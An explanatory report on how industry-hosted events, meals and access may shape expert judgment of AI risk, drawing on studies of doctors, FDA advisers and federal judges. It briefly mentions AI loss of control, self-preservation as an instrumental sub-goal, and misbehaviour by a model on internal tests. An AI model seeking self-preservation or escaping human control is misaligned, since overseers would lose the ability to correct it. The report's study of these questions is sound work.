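# How industry-hosted events and access shape expert opinion on AI risk

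## What counts as industry contact, and whose judgment of AI risk is at stake?

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI), and groups close to them, regularly host people whose work includes judging how dangerous AI is. In June 2025 the US House Committee on Ethics approved one such trip, a three-day visit to San Francisco by a congressman's chief of staff. The committee's *Traveler Form* lists a lecture by OpenAI head Sam Altman, ninety minutes at the headquarters of rival developer Anthropic, restaurant dinners at $62 and $95 per person, and a hotel room at $389 a night.

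Nothing in the filing suggests a bribe, but research on doctors, judges, bank supervisors and stock analysts has found that this kind of contact can influence professional judgment without one, often without the person noticing. It is much less certain how far this holds for opinion on AI risk.

### The basic terms

*Industry contact* means any meal, trip, event, payment, meeting or access that a company gives to someone who judges its products or conduct. The term is deliberately broad and does not imply wrongdoing.

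A *hosted event* is a dinner, tour, summit, course or retreat that a company, or a group it funds, organises or pays for. The San Francisco trip is a borderline case because its sponsor was a nonprofit, the Innovative Future Collective. *AI Lobbyists Are Flying Congressional Staffers Around the Country on Luxury Trips* (Moore, 2026) reports that 12 of the 15 members of the nonprofit's advisory committee were current or recent corporate lobbyists. At least six of them lobbied for AI companies or for investors in AI. This does not show that AI companies paid for the hotel. The afternoon at Anthropic counts as industry contact whoever paid for the trip, because the company supplied the premises and the staff.

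*Access* is a company's grant of non-public models, data, documents, premises or staff time. The company can usually withdraw access after granting it, which it can't do with a dinner it has already hosted.

Here, an *expert* is someone outside the companies whose judgment of AI risk others rely on, such as an academic, an evaluator, a policy analyst, a legislative aide or an official. This is broader than ordinary usage. A chief of staff, for example, may know little about machine learning, but a member of Congress may vote based on what the chief of staff reports. The invitation list for the San Francisco trip had 23 names, including the floor director of the Republican Speaker of the House and the Democratic leader's lead adviser on AI.

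The standard definition of a *conflict of interest* comes from medicine. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* defines it as a situation that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence a professional's judgment about a primary one. A doctor's primary interest is the patient's welfare, and an AI risk expert's is presumably getting the risk right. Secondary interests include money, career advancement, recognition and favours to friends, and most are legitimate. The conflict exists whether or not the secondary interest sways anyone, so pointing one out is not a judgment of a person's character.

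Professionals often find this unfair and ask others to look at their decisions instead. The committee answered that outsiders can rarely establish motives, and that a serious attempt would be intrusive. It also said that many of the people who depend on a decision cannot assess it, that those who can may do so only after the damage is done, and that many decisions are close calls with respectable reasons on each side.

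The committee focused on money, partly because it is easier to measure and partly because companies cannot award professional honours such as scientific prizes. The second reason looks weaker in AI, where early use of an unreleased model can lead to a publication or a reputation for being well informed. Access can therefore be a secondary interest even when no money is paid.

*Regulatory capture* is a much stronger charge. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, reserve the term for regulation that the industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly directs away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone alleging capture should therefore provide three things:

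- an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could refute;
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- deliberate action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law regulating railroads. He wrote that the older the new railroad commission grew, the more it would take the "business and railroad view of things". Later writers have repeatedly cited the letter as evidence of regulatory capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only that one interested observer predicted capture. They also distinguish strong capture, where the public would do better with no regulation or an entirely new regime, from weak capture, where regulation still does some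 net good but less than it could.

By this standard, a tour for legislative aides shows only opportunity and perhaps intent. A change in one expert's opinion is not capture either, though enough such changes could contribute to it. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about the channels through which industry might capture US policy. Fifteen named agenda-setting and ten named the capture of academia. Cultural capture is industry influence through shared identity, status or relationships rather than material reward. Seven experts named the form that works through status, in which people defer to those they see as having higher standing. These counts reflect what informed people suspect and do not measure how often such influence occurs.

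### Why judgments of AI risk are hard to check

"AI risk" here means all the risks of general-purpose AI covered in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis by more than 100 experts. The report's three categories are malicious use (fraud, cyberattacks, help with biological weapons), malfunctions, and systemic effects such as lost jobs and weakened human autonomy. Malfunctions range from ordinary unreliability to loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible.

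Some of these judgments can be checked today, because fraud has victims and cyberattacks leave traces. For risks that depend on future capabilities, Bengio and colleagues note that the evidence consists of modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theoretical analysis. Weather forecasters learn the next day whether they were right, so a few hundred forecasts show how good they are. Forecasts of catastrophe get almost no such feedback. Suppose one expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2040 at 10% and another puts it at 1%. If 2040 arrives without one, the first expert will have given that outcome a probability of 90% and the second 99%, so the evidence will favour the second by a ratio of only 1.1 to 1. Friends, funders or hosts could have shifted either expert's estimate a long way, and the outcome would not have shown it.

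Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for better evidence may leave society exposed. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma." Until the evidence improves, policymakers have to rely on someone's judgment.

Experts disagree widely about AI risk. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with a background in machine learning or AI safety. Of these, 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI, while 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about such risks, so at least about a fifth agreed with both. Many were also new to the arguments, and 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Only about one in ten of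 the people contacted responded, so the percentages are rough. Still, they suggest that a good number of experts do not have firmly settled views, and a persuasive host might find them easier to sway than committed partisans.

Developers also know more than outsiders about their models, including what data they trained them on, what safety problems came up and how the models did on internal tests. Bengio and colleagues add that leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything they offer the public. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal paper, lists this information asymmetry, along with rapid innovation and concentrated resources, among the conditions that make an industry prone to capture. Policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to people who know more, and in AI those people are largely at companies with a stake in what policymakers conclude.

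Even generous access does not fully solve this, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) illustrates. METR is an outside evaluator, an organisation that tests a company's models or safety claims without being part of the company. Anthropic let it examine extensive internal data on how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster. Much of the redacted material also had several plausible readings, so readers have to rely on the evaluators' interpretation of evidence they cannot see themselves. Nothing suggests that the evaluators weighed it badly, but an outsider would struggle to tell if they had.

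### Selection and influence

In an invented example, half the experts in a field think well of a company, and the company hosts three dinners with twenty guests each.

| Dinner | Guests who favour the company before | Guests who favour it after |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 10 | 10 |
| Tuesday | 16 | 16 |
| Wednesday | 10 | 16 |

Monday's dinner produced no net change in opinion, though two guests may have warmed to the company while two others cooled. Tuesday's guests were friendly to the company from the start, and the dinner didn't change their views. Wednesday's dinner did make its guests friendlier. A journalist who polls the guests afterwards finds that 16 out of 20 are friendly to the company at both the Tuesday and Wednesday dinners, compared with 10 out of 20 in the field, and has no way to tell which of the two dinners changed opinions.

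The surplus of friendly guests on Tuesday is *selection*, a difference in opinion caused by whom the company invited, who accepted and who stayed. *Influence* is a change in a person's judgment that would not have happened without the contact. Influence may not account for all six of Wednesday's extra supporters. If good news about the company broke that week, some of them would have changed their minds even if they had stayed home.

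The clean way to separate the dinner's effect from that of the news is to draw lots for twenty seats among forty willing guests. If 16 of the diners and 12 of those left out favour the company afterwards, the dinner accounts for about four of the six conversions among the diners and the news for the other two. Field used a design of this type for written arguments. Respondents rated nine statements about AI before and after reading one of four randomly assigned texts. The baseline text was a magazine article that mentioned neither existential risk nor human-level AI.

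Most data on expert opinion has neither random assignment to industry contact nor a record of what people thought beforehand. Field's survey asked respondents how much they agreed, on a five-point scale, that people overstate catastrophic risks. Industry respondents averaged 3.57 and safety researchers 1.57. Working at a company may make people less worried, and less worried people may be more likely to take jobs at companies. Comparing the two groups cannot separate these explanations. Testimony from guests has the same weakness. The Decoder's *Anthropic seeks advice from Christian leaders on Claude's moral and spiritual behavior* describes a two-day company summit for about 15 Christian leaders, at least two of whom said they were convinced that the company's interest was genuine. They may well have believed that when they accepted the invitation.

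Influence can improve an expert's judgment, as when a guest watches a model do something surprising and revises an opinion accordingly. This depends on the demonstration being representative, which it may not be, since the host picks it. Selection can tilt a debate even when every individual is honest. If friendly experts get the invitations, they also get the first-hand knowledge, which gives journalists and legislators a reason to listen to them over the sceptics who did not attend.

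### The case for contact

The simplest argument for contact is that people cannot judge systems they have never seen. Anthropic makes this case in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company says it cannot publish everything because some safety-relevant information would help malicious actors or competitors, so it gives selected evaluators deep access and has them share their evidence and conclusions. It also says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess.

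Access of this kind can produce disagreement as well as reassurance. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) draws on a private version of the company's August risk report and other non-public data. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. A critic with only the public version could have suspected this but would have had far less evidence for it. This one case does not show that evaluators with access are generally free to say what they think.

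Companies can learn from their guests, too. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) describes meetings with scholars, clergy and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. In one session, scholars of neuroscience and character formation discussed how a mentor can act as an external conscience. The company then gave its model, Claude, a tool it could call mid-task for a short reminder of its ethical commitments, and found markedly less misbehaviour on several internal tests. This is the company's own account, and it had not yet worked out whether the reminder or the pause caused the improvement. According to the same announcement, Anthropic also wanted to tell its guests what it expects AI to do to society and what it thinks the world should do about the risks.

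Medicine also offers some support for industry contact. The committee behind the National Academies definition acknowledged that ties between doctors and industry have produced important benefits, especially new tests and treatments. It wanted to manage conflicts of interest without abolishing those ties.

### Why the evidence comes from other professions

The strongest evidence on how industry contact affects judgment comes from fields where researchers can count both contacts and decisions. In medicine, they can look up what a doctor prescribed and, often, whether a drug company bought that doctor lunch. There is no comparable record of experts' opinions about loss of control of AI, so applying the medical findings to AI has to be justified separately.

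If small favours create a sense of obligation in doctors, AI researchers are unlikely to be immune, and judgments that nobody can check leave more room for bias than those a laboratory test might overturn. But an expert may learn a great deal about an unreleased model by spending a day with it, whereas a doctor learns little about a drug from a free lunch, so an expert's change of mind is harder to interpret. Experts on AI risk also tend to state their views in public, where rivals can attack them, while a doctor writing a prescription usually faces no such opposition. The comparison with doctors is probably closest for a dinner with legislative aides. Evaluators who spend months inside a company are more like bank supervisors.

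## Does a free meal change what a doctor prescribes?

Drug companies in the United States send sales representatives to doctors' offices to promote particular drugs, and the representatives usually bring food. Since August 2013 a federal database called Open Payments has recorded almost all of these meals, along with speaking fees, travel and other payments. Researchers can match its entries to prescriptions under Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers Americans over 65.

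### Doctors who accept meals prescribe more of the drug

In *Pharmaceutical industry-sponsored meals and physician prescribing patterns for medicare beneficiaries*, DeJong, Aguilar and colleagues (2016) matched the two sets of records for 2013. Their sample was 279,669 doctors who prescribed in at least one of four drug classes. The researchers looked for payments made between August and December in connection with the most-prescribed brand-name drug in each class. They found 63,524, so most of the doctors can't have received any. Meals made up 95% of the payments and cost less than $20 on average.

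Doctors who had accepted a single meal promoting one of these drugs prescribed it more often, relative to its competitors, than doctors who had not. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for each doctor's speciality, practice setting, demographics and prescribing volume. They reported the gap as an odds ratio, which is easy to misread. The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If a drug accounts for 10% of the prescriptions in its class, its odds are 10 to 90, or about 0.11. An odds ratio of 1.70 raises the odds to about 0.19, or a share of about 16%.

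The last column of the table shows the same calculation for the four drugs. The results are only a rough guide, because the average share includes doctors who had already received a meal.

| Promoted drug | Compared with | Average share of class | Odds ratio, one meal | Share this would imply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosuvastatin | Other statins (cholesterol) | 8.8% | 1.18 | 10.2% |
| Olmesartan | Other ACE inhibitors and ARBs (blood pressure) | 1.6% | 1.52 | 2.4% |
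| Nebivolol | Other beta blockers (heart and blood pressure) | 3.3% | 1.70 | 5.5% |
| Desvenlafaxine | Other SSRIs and SNRIs (antidepressants) | 0.6% | 2.18 | 1.3% |

Desvenlafaxine has the largest odds ratio but the smallest change in share, because doubling its very small share adds little. Doctors who had several meals, or meals costing more than $20, prescribed even more of the promoted drug.

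DeJong and colleagues rightly describe this as an association, not cause and effect. Sales representatives choose whom to visit and have data on what each doctor prescribes, so a doctor may get lunch because she already prescribes a lot of the drug. Doctors who like brand-name drugs may also be more willing to see sales representatives. Either would be selection, as with the friendly guests at Tuesday's dinner in the earlier example. The prescriptions cover all of 2013 but the meals only its last five months, so some of the prescribing that the study links to a meal must have happened before the meal. The confidence intervals are very narrow (1.69 to 1.72 for nebivolol) because the sample is large, but a large sample doesn't correct any of these problems.

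Reviews of other studies have found similar results. *Association between physicians' interaction with pharmaceutical companies and their clinical practices*, a systematic review of research up to July 2016, covered 19 studies, 15 of which linked promotional contact to more or poorer prescribing. *Associations between pharmaceutical industry interactions with physicians and chronic nonmalignant pain management* (Gharbia, Iladiva and colleagues, 2026) covered ten American studies of painkiller prescribing, containing 44 comparisons. In 38 of them, doctors with industry contact prescribed more, or their prescriptions cost more. In the other six, prescribing fell under policies that restricted marketing.

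The agreement among all 44 comparisons is weaker evidence than it sounds. Counting directions ignores how large each difference is, and the comparisons are far from independent, since at least six of the ten studies matched the same two federal databases. If targeting distorts one comparison, it probably distorts the rest in the same direction. Gharbia and colleagues could pool only two studies on spending. The pooled difference was $4,785 per doctor per year, but the two studies' results differed widely. They rated their certainty as moderate for the amount and cost of prescribing and low for dosage. The six comparisons on marketing restrictions are more interesting than their number suggests, because the change in contact came from an institution's policy rather than from a sales representative's guess about who would prescribe.

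### Taking targeting out of the comparison

In *Drug Firms' Payments and Physicians' Prescribing Behavior in Medicare Part D*, Carey, Lieber and Miller (2021) measured the targeting directly. Their data covered nearly four million payments for 574 drugs between 2013 and 2015, more than 95% of them for food, worth $16 on average. Before their first payment, doctors who later received one accounted for 9% more spending on the drug being promoted than doctors who never did. In a simple comparison of the two groups, that 9% would look like an effect of the meals.

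They solved this by comparing each doctor with herself over time. Suppose Dr Hill has 20 patients a month on a drug, accepts a lunch from its maker, and then has 22. Dr Reyes never accepts a lunch and goes from 10 patients to 11 over the same months. Hill gained two patients and Reyes one, so the lunch accounts for at most one extra patient, or 5% of what Hill prescribed before. Comparing only their later totals would wrongly suggest that lunch doubles prescribing, because Hill already had twice as many patients on the drug before the lunch.

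With hundreds of thousands of doctors, a regression does the same job. It splits the prescribing of a given drug by a given doctor in a given month into four parts:

*prescribing = this doctor's usual level for this drug + the general level for this drug that month + the effect of being so many months before or after the first payment + noise*

The first two parts are called fixed effects. The doctor-and-drug effect accounts for anything about Dr Hill that doesn't change during the study, such as her speciality or a long-standing fondness for the brand. The drug-and-month effect accounts for anything that changes all doctors' prescribing at once, such as a television campaign. The researchers also controlled for payments from makers of competing drugs.

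The third part makes this an event study. Carey, Lieber and Miller line up the doctors by the month of their first payment and estimate a separate effect for each month before and after it. The months before are a check on the method, because if representatives were seeking out doctors whose use of the drug was already climbing, the climb would be visible before the first meal. They drop every pairing of doctor and drug with a payment before August 2014, so that the remaining pairings have a year without payments before the first one.

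They found no such trend. After the first payment, the number of patients on the drug rose gradually, as expected when most patients get a new prescription only at their next appointment. It returned to its old level after about nine months. The increase averaged 2.2% over the first six months and 1.8% over the whole year. Spending on the drug rose more, by 7.6% over the year, because the effect was concentrated among expensive drugs. The results hardly changed when the researchers included only payments of $20 or less, so a rule against lavish gifts alone would leave most of the effect in place.

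These numbers reflect the start of a relationship rather than a single meal. Doctors who received one payment received an average of 2.8 within twelve months, including the first, and there may also have been unrecorded visits without food. The design also can't rule out a coincidence of timing. If a doctor decides to start using a drug and then invites the representative in to explain the dosing, the rise in prescriptions begins with the meal even though the decision came first. But this would have to happen often to produce the whole pattern, and it wouldn't easily explain why the effect fades within the year.

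Cancer treatment is a harder test because the drugs are expensive and the patients are very ill. In *Nothing for Something*, Carey, Daly and Li (2024) applied the same method to cancer drugs that doctors give by injection or infusion. Of more than 20,000 doctors, 67% had received at least one payment connected with a cancer drug between 2014 and 2018, and again nearly all the payments were meals. Spending on the promoted drug jumped in the month of the first payment and averaged 4.1% higher over the following twelve months, after which the increase faded. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error that implies a range from under 1% to about 7.5%. The sample leans towards doctors with occasional company contact, because those whom companies visit constantly rarely have a prior year without payments.

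### The argument that meals educate

Companies and many doctors answer that prescribing should rise if the visits are useful. Drugs change quickly, doctors are busy, and the representative knows the trial results. On this view, the lunch only gives the representative half an hour of a doctor's attention, and what the doctor learns in that time improves prescribing.

This can be tested, because a doctor who has learned something useful should choose better drugs, give them to the right patients, or see those patients do better.

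Carey, Lieber and Miller collected trial results on how well each drug worked among statins, one group of blood-pressure drugs and antipsychotics, and used them to calculate the average effectiveness of what each doctor prescribed. This average did not change after a doctor received a payment. They could rule out an average decline of more than 0.007 standard deviations, a tiny amount. So the meals did not lead doctors to prescribe plainly inferior drugs, or better ones. The measure is crude because it gives each drug one score for all patients and relies on published trials, from which companies may have withheld bad results.

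They also looked at five major drugs that lost patent protection during the study. A doctor acting in the company's interest would keep patients on the expensive brand after a cheaper generic arrived, but doctors who had received payments switched their patients at least as fast as the others. This is only partly reassuring. For four of the five drugs, the companies had cut their payments to around zero by the time the generic arrived, so there was little current influence left to detect. Pharmacists can also often substitute the generic without asking the doctor.

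Carey, Daly and Li examined survival among cancer patients, whereas none of the studies in the older systematic review had measured any clinical outcome. After a first payment, doctors gave cancer drugs to 6.3% more patients. The patients they treated were also healthier to begin with, which alone should have lowered the death rate, yet it did not fall. They could rule out a drop in one-year mortality of more than about 0.74 percentage points. Two-thirds of the payments promoted immunotherapies, a newer kind of treatment that had done well in trials. If the extra drug spending had produced the benefits seen in those trials, mortality should have fallen by about two points.

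Healthier patients might benefit after the one or two years the data cover, and a drug with milder side effects can be worth having even if nobody lives longer. Within those limits, the result weakens the education defence, because cancer medicine is the field where doctors have the most new evidence to keep up with.

Blood thinners provide a more direct test of whether doctors learn which patients need a drug. *Drug Diffusion through Peer Networks* (Agha and Zeltzer, 2022) found that payments increased prescriptions both to patients for whom the drugs were recommended and to patients who, for medical reasons, should not have been taking them. If doctors had been learning the right use of blood thinners, prescriptions to the second group ought to have fallen.

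The best evidence for the defence comes from *No Free Lunch?* (Grennan, Myers and colleagues, 2024), an economics study of cardiologists' prescriptions for two statins, Lipitor and Crestor, in 2011 and 2012. Lipitor's patent did not expire until the end of 2011, and that year both drugs cost patients about seven times as much as generic statins. Two-thirds of the cardiologists in the sample had accepted a meal from at least one of the two makers. On the face of it, the meals did not increase prescribing, since doctors who had eaten with a drug's maker gave that drug 3.3% of their prescriptions, compared with 3.6% for doctors who had not.

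To find out what caused this, the researchers needed meals that doctors received, or missed, for reasons unrelated to their own habits. Some teaching hospitals had strict rules on contact with drug companies. Where such a hospital employed many of the local doctors, companies had less to gain from visiting the area and sent fewer representatives, so even cardiologists with no ties to the hospital got fewer meals. The researchers estimated the meals' effect by comparing these cardiologists with similar ones in areas where hospitals had laxer rules. This method, known as an instrumental variable, assumes that a strict hospital affects the prescribing of nearby doctors outside it only through the meals they miss. The assumption could fail if strict hospitals also influence how those doctors think about brand-name drugs, although the researchers controlled for many local differences.

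By this estimate, a relationship that included meals raised prescribing of the promoted statin by about a third for the average cardiologist. The estimated increase was 54% for the doctors whom companies courted and 8% for those they passed over, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The companies had picked doctors who had many patients, prescribed relatively little of the drug and were likely to respond. The meals brought these doctors roughly up to the level of everyone else, which is why the raw figures showed no gap.

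This seems to conflict with the 9% head start that Carey, Lieber and Miller measured, but both can be true, because a busy doctor can prescribe a lot of a drug in total and still give it to a small fraction of her patients. Selection can therefore hide influence as well as imitate it. If an AI company invited people who used to be more critical than others, its hospitality may still have had an effect even if its guests now hold the same views as everyone else.

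Grennan and colleagues estimate that the meals raised overall statin use by 5% and left patients better off. About 42% of the additional Lipitor and Crestor prescriptions replaced cheaper generics, and the rest went to people who would otherwise have taken no statin. American cardiology guidelines implied that statin use should have been 24% higher than it was. If doctors had already been prescribing the right amount, patients and insurers would have paid more for little benefit. When the researchers put a value on the extra years of life found in a large trial, the benefit to patients exceeded what they and their insurers paid.

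This is a real benefit, and the study is careful. The finding depends on how closely Medicare patients resemble the trial participants, though the researchers calculate that it holds as long as more than 61% of those patients would benefit as much as the participants did. The calculation doesn't show that doctors learned anything, because it requires only that they prescribed more of an underused drug. It would come out the same if they had merely wanted to be nice to the representative. Grennan and colleagues think information or reminders are a plausible explanation but call their evidence for it indirect.

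They also warn against applying the result to other drugs, citing the devastating effects of marketing the opioid OxyContin. Statin patients gained because companies wanted to sell more of a drug that happened to be medically underused. Nothing in the way companies choose doctors ensures this. By the same estimates, the typical cardiologist who received meals brought in about $2,400 in added profit, while courting the typical one who didn't would have lost the company about $1,200.

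Some of the dispute between "education" and "influence" may also be impossible to settle with these data, because doctors got the food and the sales talk together. None of these studies has a group of doctors who got only the talk or only the lunch, so they measure the combined effect of the visit.

### Do rival companies cancel each other out?

Some doctors say that they accept hospitality from every company and so end up favouring none. The best support for this comes from the expert committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on whether to approve drugs. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) compared members' votes with their financial ties. The data covered 15 years, about 380 meetings and almost 16,000 votes, according to The Milbank Quarterly, which published the study. Members with ties only to the company behind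 the drug tended to vote in its favour. The odds of a favourable vote were about five times as high for members who sat on advisory boards for that company and no other. Members who also had ties to its competitors showed no such bias.

However, *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, a later systematic review, describes the evidence on members' votes as mixed, with several studies finding no significant link. The pattern was clearer among members of the public who spoke at the meetings. Those with financial ties had three to six times the odds of testifying in the drug's favour. A good part of that is probably selection, because companies have reason to support people who already like their products. Selection probably affects Pham-Kanter's result for committee members too, since an expert whom five companies want may already have been more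 independent, or more eminent, than one whom a single company wants.

Balanced contact with competing companies is fairly uncommon among practising doctors. Carey, Lieber and Miller found that when a doctor received payments for a drug, in 81% of cases the doctor received none for any other drug in its class. In *How often do oncologists receive industry payments from competing companies?*, Keetley, Zakaria and colleagues (2026) used records for 2,460 oncologists from 2017 to 2019 to examine three kinds of cancer drug, each with three competing brands. The share of oncologists who had received payments connected with all three brands ranged from 1.6% for one kind to 34.3% for a group of breast cancer drugs. Nearly all of these payments were food. Even for the breast cancer drugs, only 1.3% of oncologists had received something other than food and drink from all three companies.

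Prescribing still differed when oncologists had contact with every company. In that same group of drugs, ribociclib made up 3.3% of prescriptions from oncologists with payments from all three companies, compared with 0.1% from those with none. The share for palbociclib, the market leader, was 93.5% in the first group and 97.3% in the second. If the payments had cancelled out, each drug's share should have been about the same in both groups.

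However, the three companies paid these oncologists different amounts. Payments connected with ribociclib, excluding research funding, averaged $1,278 per oncologist, more than twice the figure for palbociclib, so the difference in prescribing favored the drug with the higher payments. The comparison is also a snapshot, with the same weakness as the 2013 study of meals. Oncologists whom every company courts are more often heavy prescribers, and may see unusual patients or try newer drugs sooner. Keetley and colleagues conclude only that competing payments may not balance each other, and the data support little more than that.

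The direction of the remaining influence matters because it could favor a worse drug. Among lung cancer drugs, osimertinib had emerged as the better treatment by the end of the period. Oncologists who had received payments for two of the three brands, mostly osimertinib and the older afatinib, wrote 33% of their prescriptions for afatinib, compared with 16% for those who had received no payments. If the payments caused this difference, contact with osimertinib's maker did not cancel the effect of contact with afatinib's maker.

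Competition can also cancel one kind of influence without affecting another. In the statin market, many cardiologists ate with the makers of both Lipitor and Crestor, and the companies partly took business from each other. Grennan and colleagues estimate that meals raised the use of the two brands by 19% overall, much less than the 54% for the doctors each company courted. But both companies wanted doctors to prescribe expensive statins, so neither offset the other's influence on that choice. An expert on AI risk who dines with three rival developers may hear three views on whose model is safest, but if all three oppose the same regulation, the expert will hear only the case against it from them.

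### A small effect across many decisions

Estimates of the effect range from about 2% more patients in the broadest study to about a third more prescribing among cardiologists, but they measure different things. The event studies measure what changes when contact begins after a year without any, while the statin study compares a continuing relationship with none. Statins and cardiologists may also be unusual. The event studies are the better guide to the start of ordinary, occasional contact. They show an average change of a few percent in the number of patients and somewhat more in spending.

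An individual doctor would hardly notice this effect. Carey, Lieber and Miller used a 20% sample of Medicare data. Scaled up to all patients in Medicare's drug plans, their estimate means that a doctor who normally had six or seven such patients on a drug had about 0.12 more in an average month after the first payment, or one extra patient for every eight doctors. A doctor who went back through her own records would see nothing unusual, and could give a respectable medical reason for every prescription.

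The visits bring the company more in sales than they cost. In a calculation they call speculative, Carey, Lieber and Miller put the cost of a visit at $213, of which only about $18 is the payment to the doctor. A year of contact then costs about $600 per doctor and brings in about $3,050 in additional sales. Payments may also affect what doctors who never accepted anything prescribe. Agha and Zeltzer estimate that payments raised prescriptions of the promoted blood thinners by 23% over three years, and that a quarter of the increase came from colleagues of the doctors who were paid. By the end of 2015, companies had made payments to 29% of the doctors in Medicare's drug programme.

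## What do industry-funded trips and courses do to the people who attend?

A sales representative's lunch takes perhaps half an hour of a doctor's day, while a hosted event can last from a few days to several weeks. The guest gets travel, a hotel, lectures chosen by the host and the company of other guests, far from colleagues who might disagree. This makes it harder to trace a change of mind to any one part of the event, and the findings on meals are a poor guide to how large the change will be.

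### Symposia at holiday resorts

The best-known study of sponsored trips is small and old. *The effects of pharmaceutical firm enticements on physician prescribing patterns* (Orlowski and Wateska, 1992) compared the use of two drugs before and after companies took doctors on all-expenses-paid trips to symposia at popular sunbelt resorts. Both drugs were intravenous and only for hospital patients, so the researchers could track their use through pharmacy stock reports, from 22 months before each symposium to 17 months after. Average use of the first drug rose from 81 units to 272, and of the second from 34 to 87. Use at large hospitals across the country did not change comparably over the same period. The researchers also interviewed ten invited doctors per symposium, and most of those who went believed such a trip would not affect their prescribing.

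These are huge increases, but the study design is weak. Stock reports show how much of a drug left the pharmacy but not who prescribed it, and there was no comparison group of similar doctors who stayed at home. The statistical test compared the readings before the trip with those after it and ignored their order, so a drug whose use was already rising steadily could also have shown a significant increase. The national figures help to rule out a nationwide rise, but not a local one. Perhaps the hospital's specialists had already decided to use more of the drug and accepted the invitation because they were interested in it. The Cato Institute's *Uncertain Diagnosis* raises this objection to research on drug promotion in general.

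Other early studies found smaller increases or no link. *Information from Pharmaceutical Companies and the Quality, Quantity, and Cost of Physicians' Prescribing*, a 2010 systematic review, includes a study of three sponsored courses on heart and blood-pressure drugs. Six months after the courses, prescriptions for the sponsors' drugs had risen by 5.6%, 12.4% and 18.7%. Another study in the review found no link between sponsored meetings and prescriptions for the sleeping pill temazepam.

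*Physicians and the pharmaceutical industry* (Wazana, 2000) reviewed 29 studies of doctors' dealings with drug companies. Doctors who attended sponsored courses, or accepted money for travel or lodging, prescribed more of the sponsor's drug. The sponsored courses also highlighted that drug more than other courses did, so doctors could have come to favour it without feeling grateful to the company.

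Research on sponsored courses has grown little since. *Association between physicians' interaction with pharmaceutical companies and their clinical practices*, the systematic review of research up to 2016, included only two studies of them, one of which was Orlowski and Wateska's. The other found that doctors who said they never went to sponsored courses wrote 83% of their prescriptions for generics, compared with 76% among those who did. But doctors who already preferred generics may have been less inclined to attend.

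Doctors' own opinions don't settle whether sponsored events influence them. Most of the guests in Orlowski and Wateska's study expected no effect, whereas 81% of the doctors in a 2022 survey in Jordan agreed that company-sponsored courses affect prescribing. *Contact between Doctors and the Pharmaceutical Industry*, a 2014 German study, compared doctors' impressions with their prescribing data. What they prescribed was linked to attendance at sponsored courses but not to how influenced they felt.

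### Economics courses for federal judges

The evidence on judges is much better. In 1976 the legal scholar Henry Manne started the Economics Institute for Federal Judges, a course in applying economic reasoning to law that ran until 1998. *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2024) matched the course's attendance records to judges' later decisions.

Corporations and pro-business foundations supplied much of the money. Donors included Exxon, General Motors, Pfizer and US Steel. In 1980 the Washington Post counted 105 corporate contributors and observed that they almost always had a case before some federal judge. Manne recalled asking eleven large corporations for $10,000 each, in letters that heavily emphasized antitrust law, and all eleven paid.

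Henry Manne's Law and Economics Center paid all the judges' expenses at a beachside hotel and invited their families. The early courses lasted three weeks, with classes six days a week that began at nine in the morning and sometimes ended after ten at night. Teachers and judges called each other by their first names. The lecturers were eminent economists, including Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson. By 1990, about 40% of federal judges had attended, including many appointed by Democratic presidents.

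Ash and colleagues used the centre's admissions policy to estimate the course's effect. The centre took judges in the order they applied, and until the late 1980s it had more applicants than places. Two judges on the same court might both apply in 1979, with one getting a place in 1980 and the other waiting until 1982. If their rulings have diverged by 1981, the course is a likely reason, because both wanted to take it.

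Ash and colleagues extended this comparison to all the judges who ever attended. They used a regression similar to those in the studies of doctors' meals, with fixed effects for each judge and for each court in each year. Courts assign most cases at random, so judges on the same court in the same year hear a similar mix. The researchers left out judges who never attended because their decisions had been following a different trend. The comparison group included judges who had taken the course some years earlier, which is valid only if the course's effect on them had stopped changing.

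The researchers measured economic language with word embeddings, a technique that gives each word a position based on the words that tend to appear near it. For example, "economics" ends up closer to "markets" than to "constitution". An opinion scores highly if its words lie close to terms such as "externalities", "efficiency" and "transaction costs".

The table shows the estimated changes in the first five or six years after attendance, with approximate 95% confidence intervals.

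| Outcome | Estimated change | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Economic language in appeals court opinions | +0.36 standard deviations | 0.10 to 0.61 |
| Votes against labour and environmental agencies | +16 percentage points | 3 to 29 |
| Conservative votes in economics cases | +30 points | 5 to 56 |
| Conservative votes in other cases | +6 points | −9 to 20 |
| Prison sentences in criminal cases | +6 points | 1 to 12 |

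The increase in economic language was larger before 1987, when the ideas were newer to most judges. It disappeared over longer periods, but the study's design is poor for measuring lasting effects because the judges who had to wait eventually took the course too.

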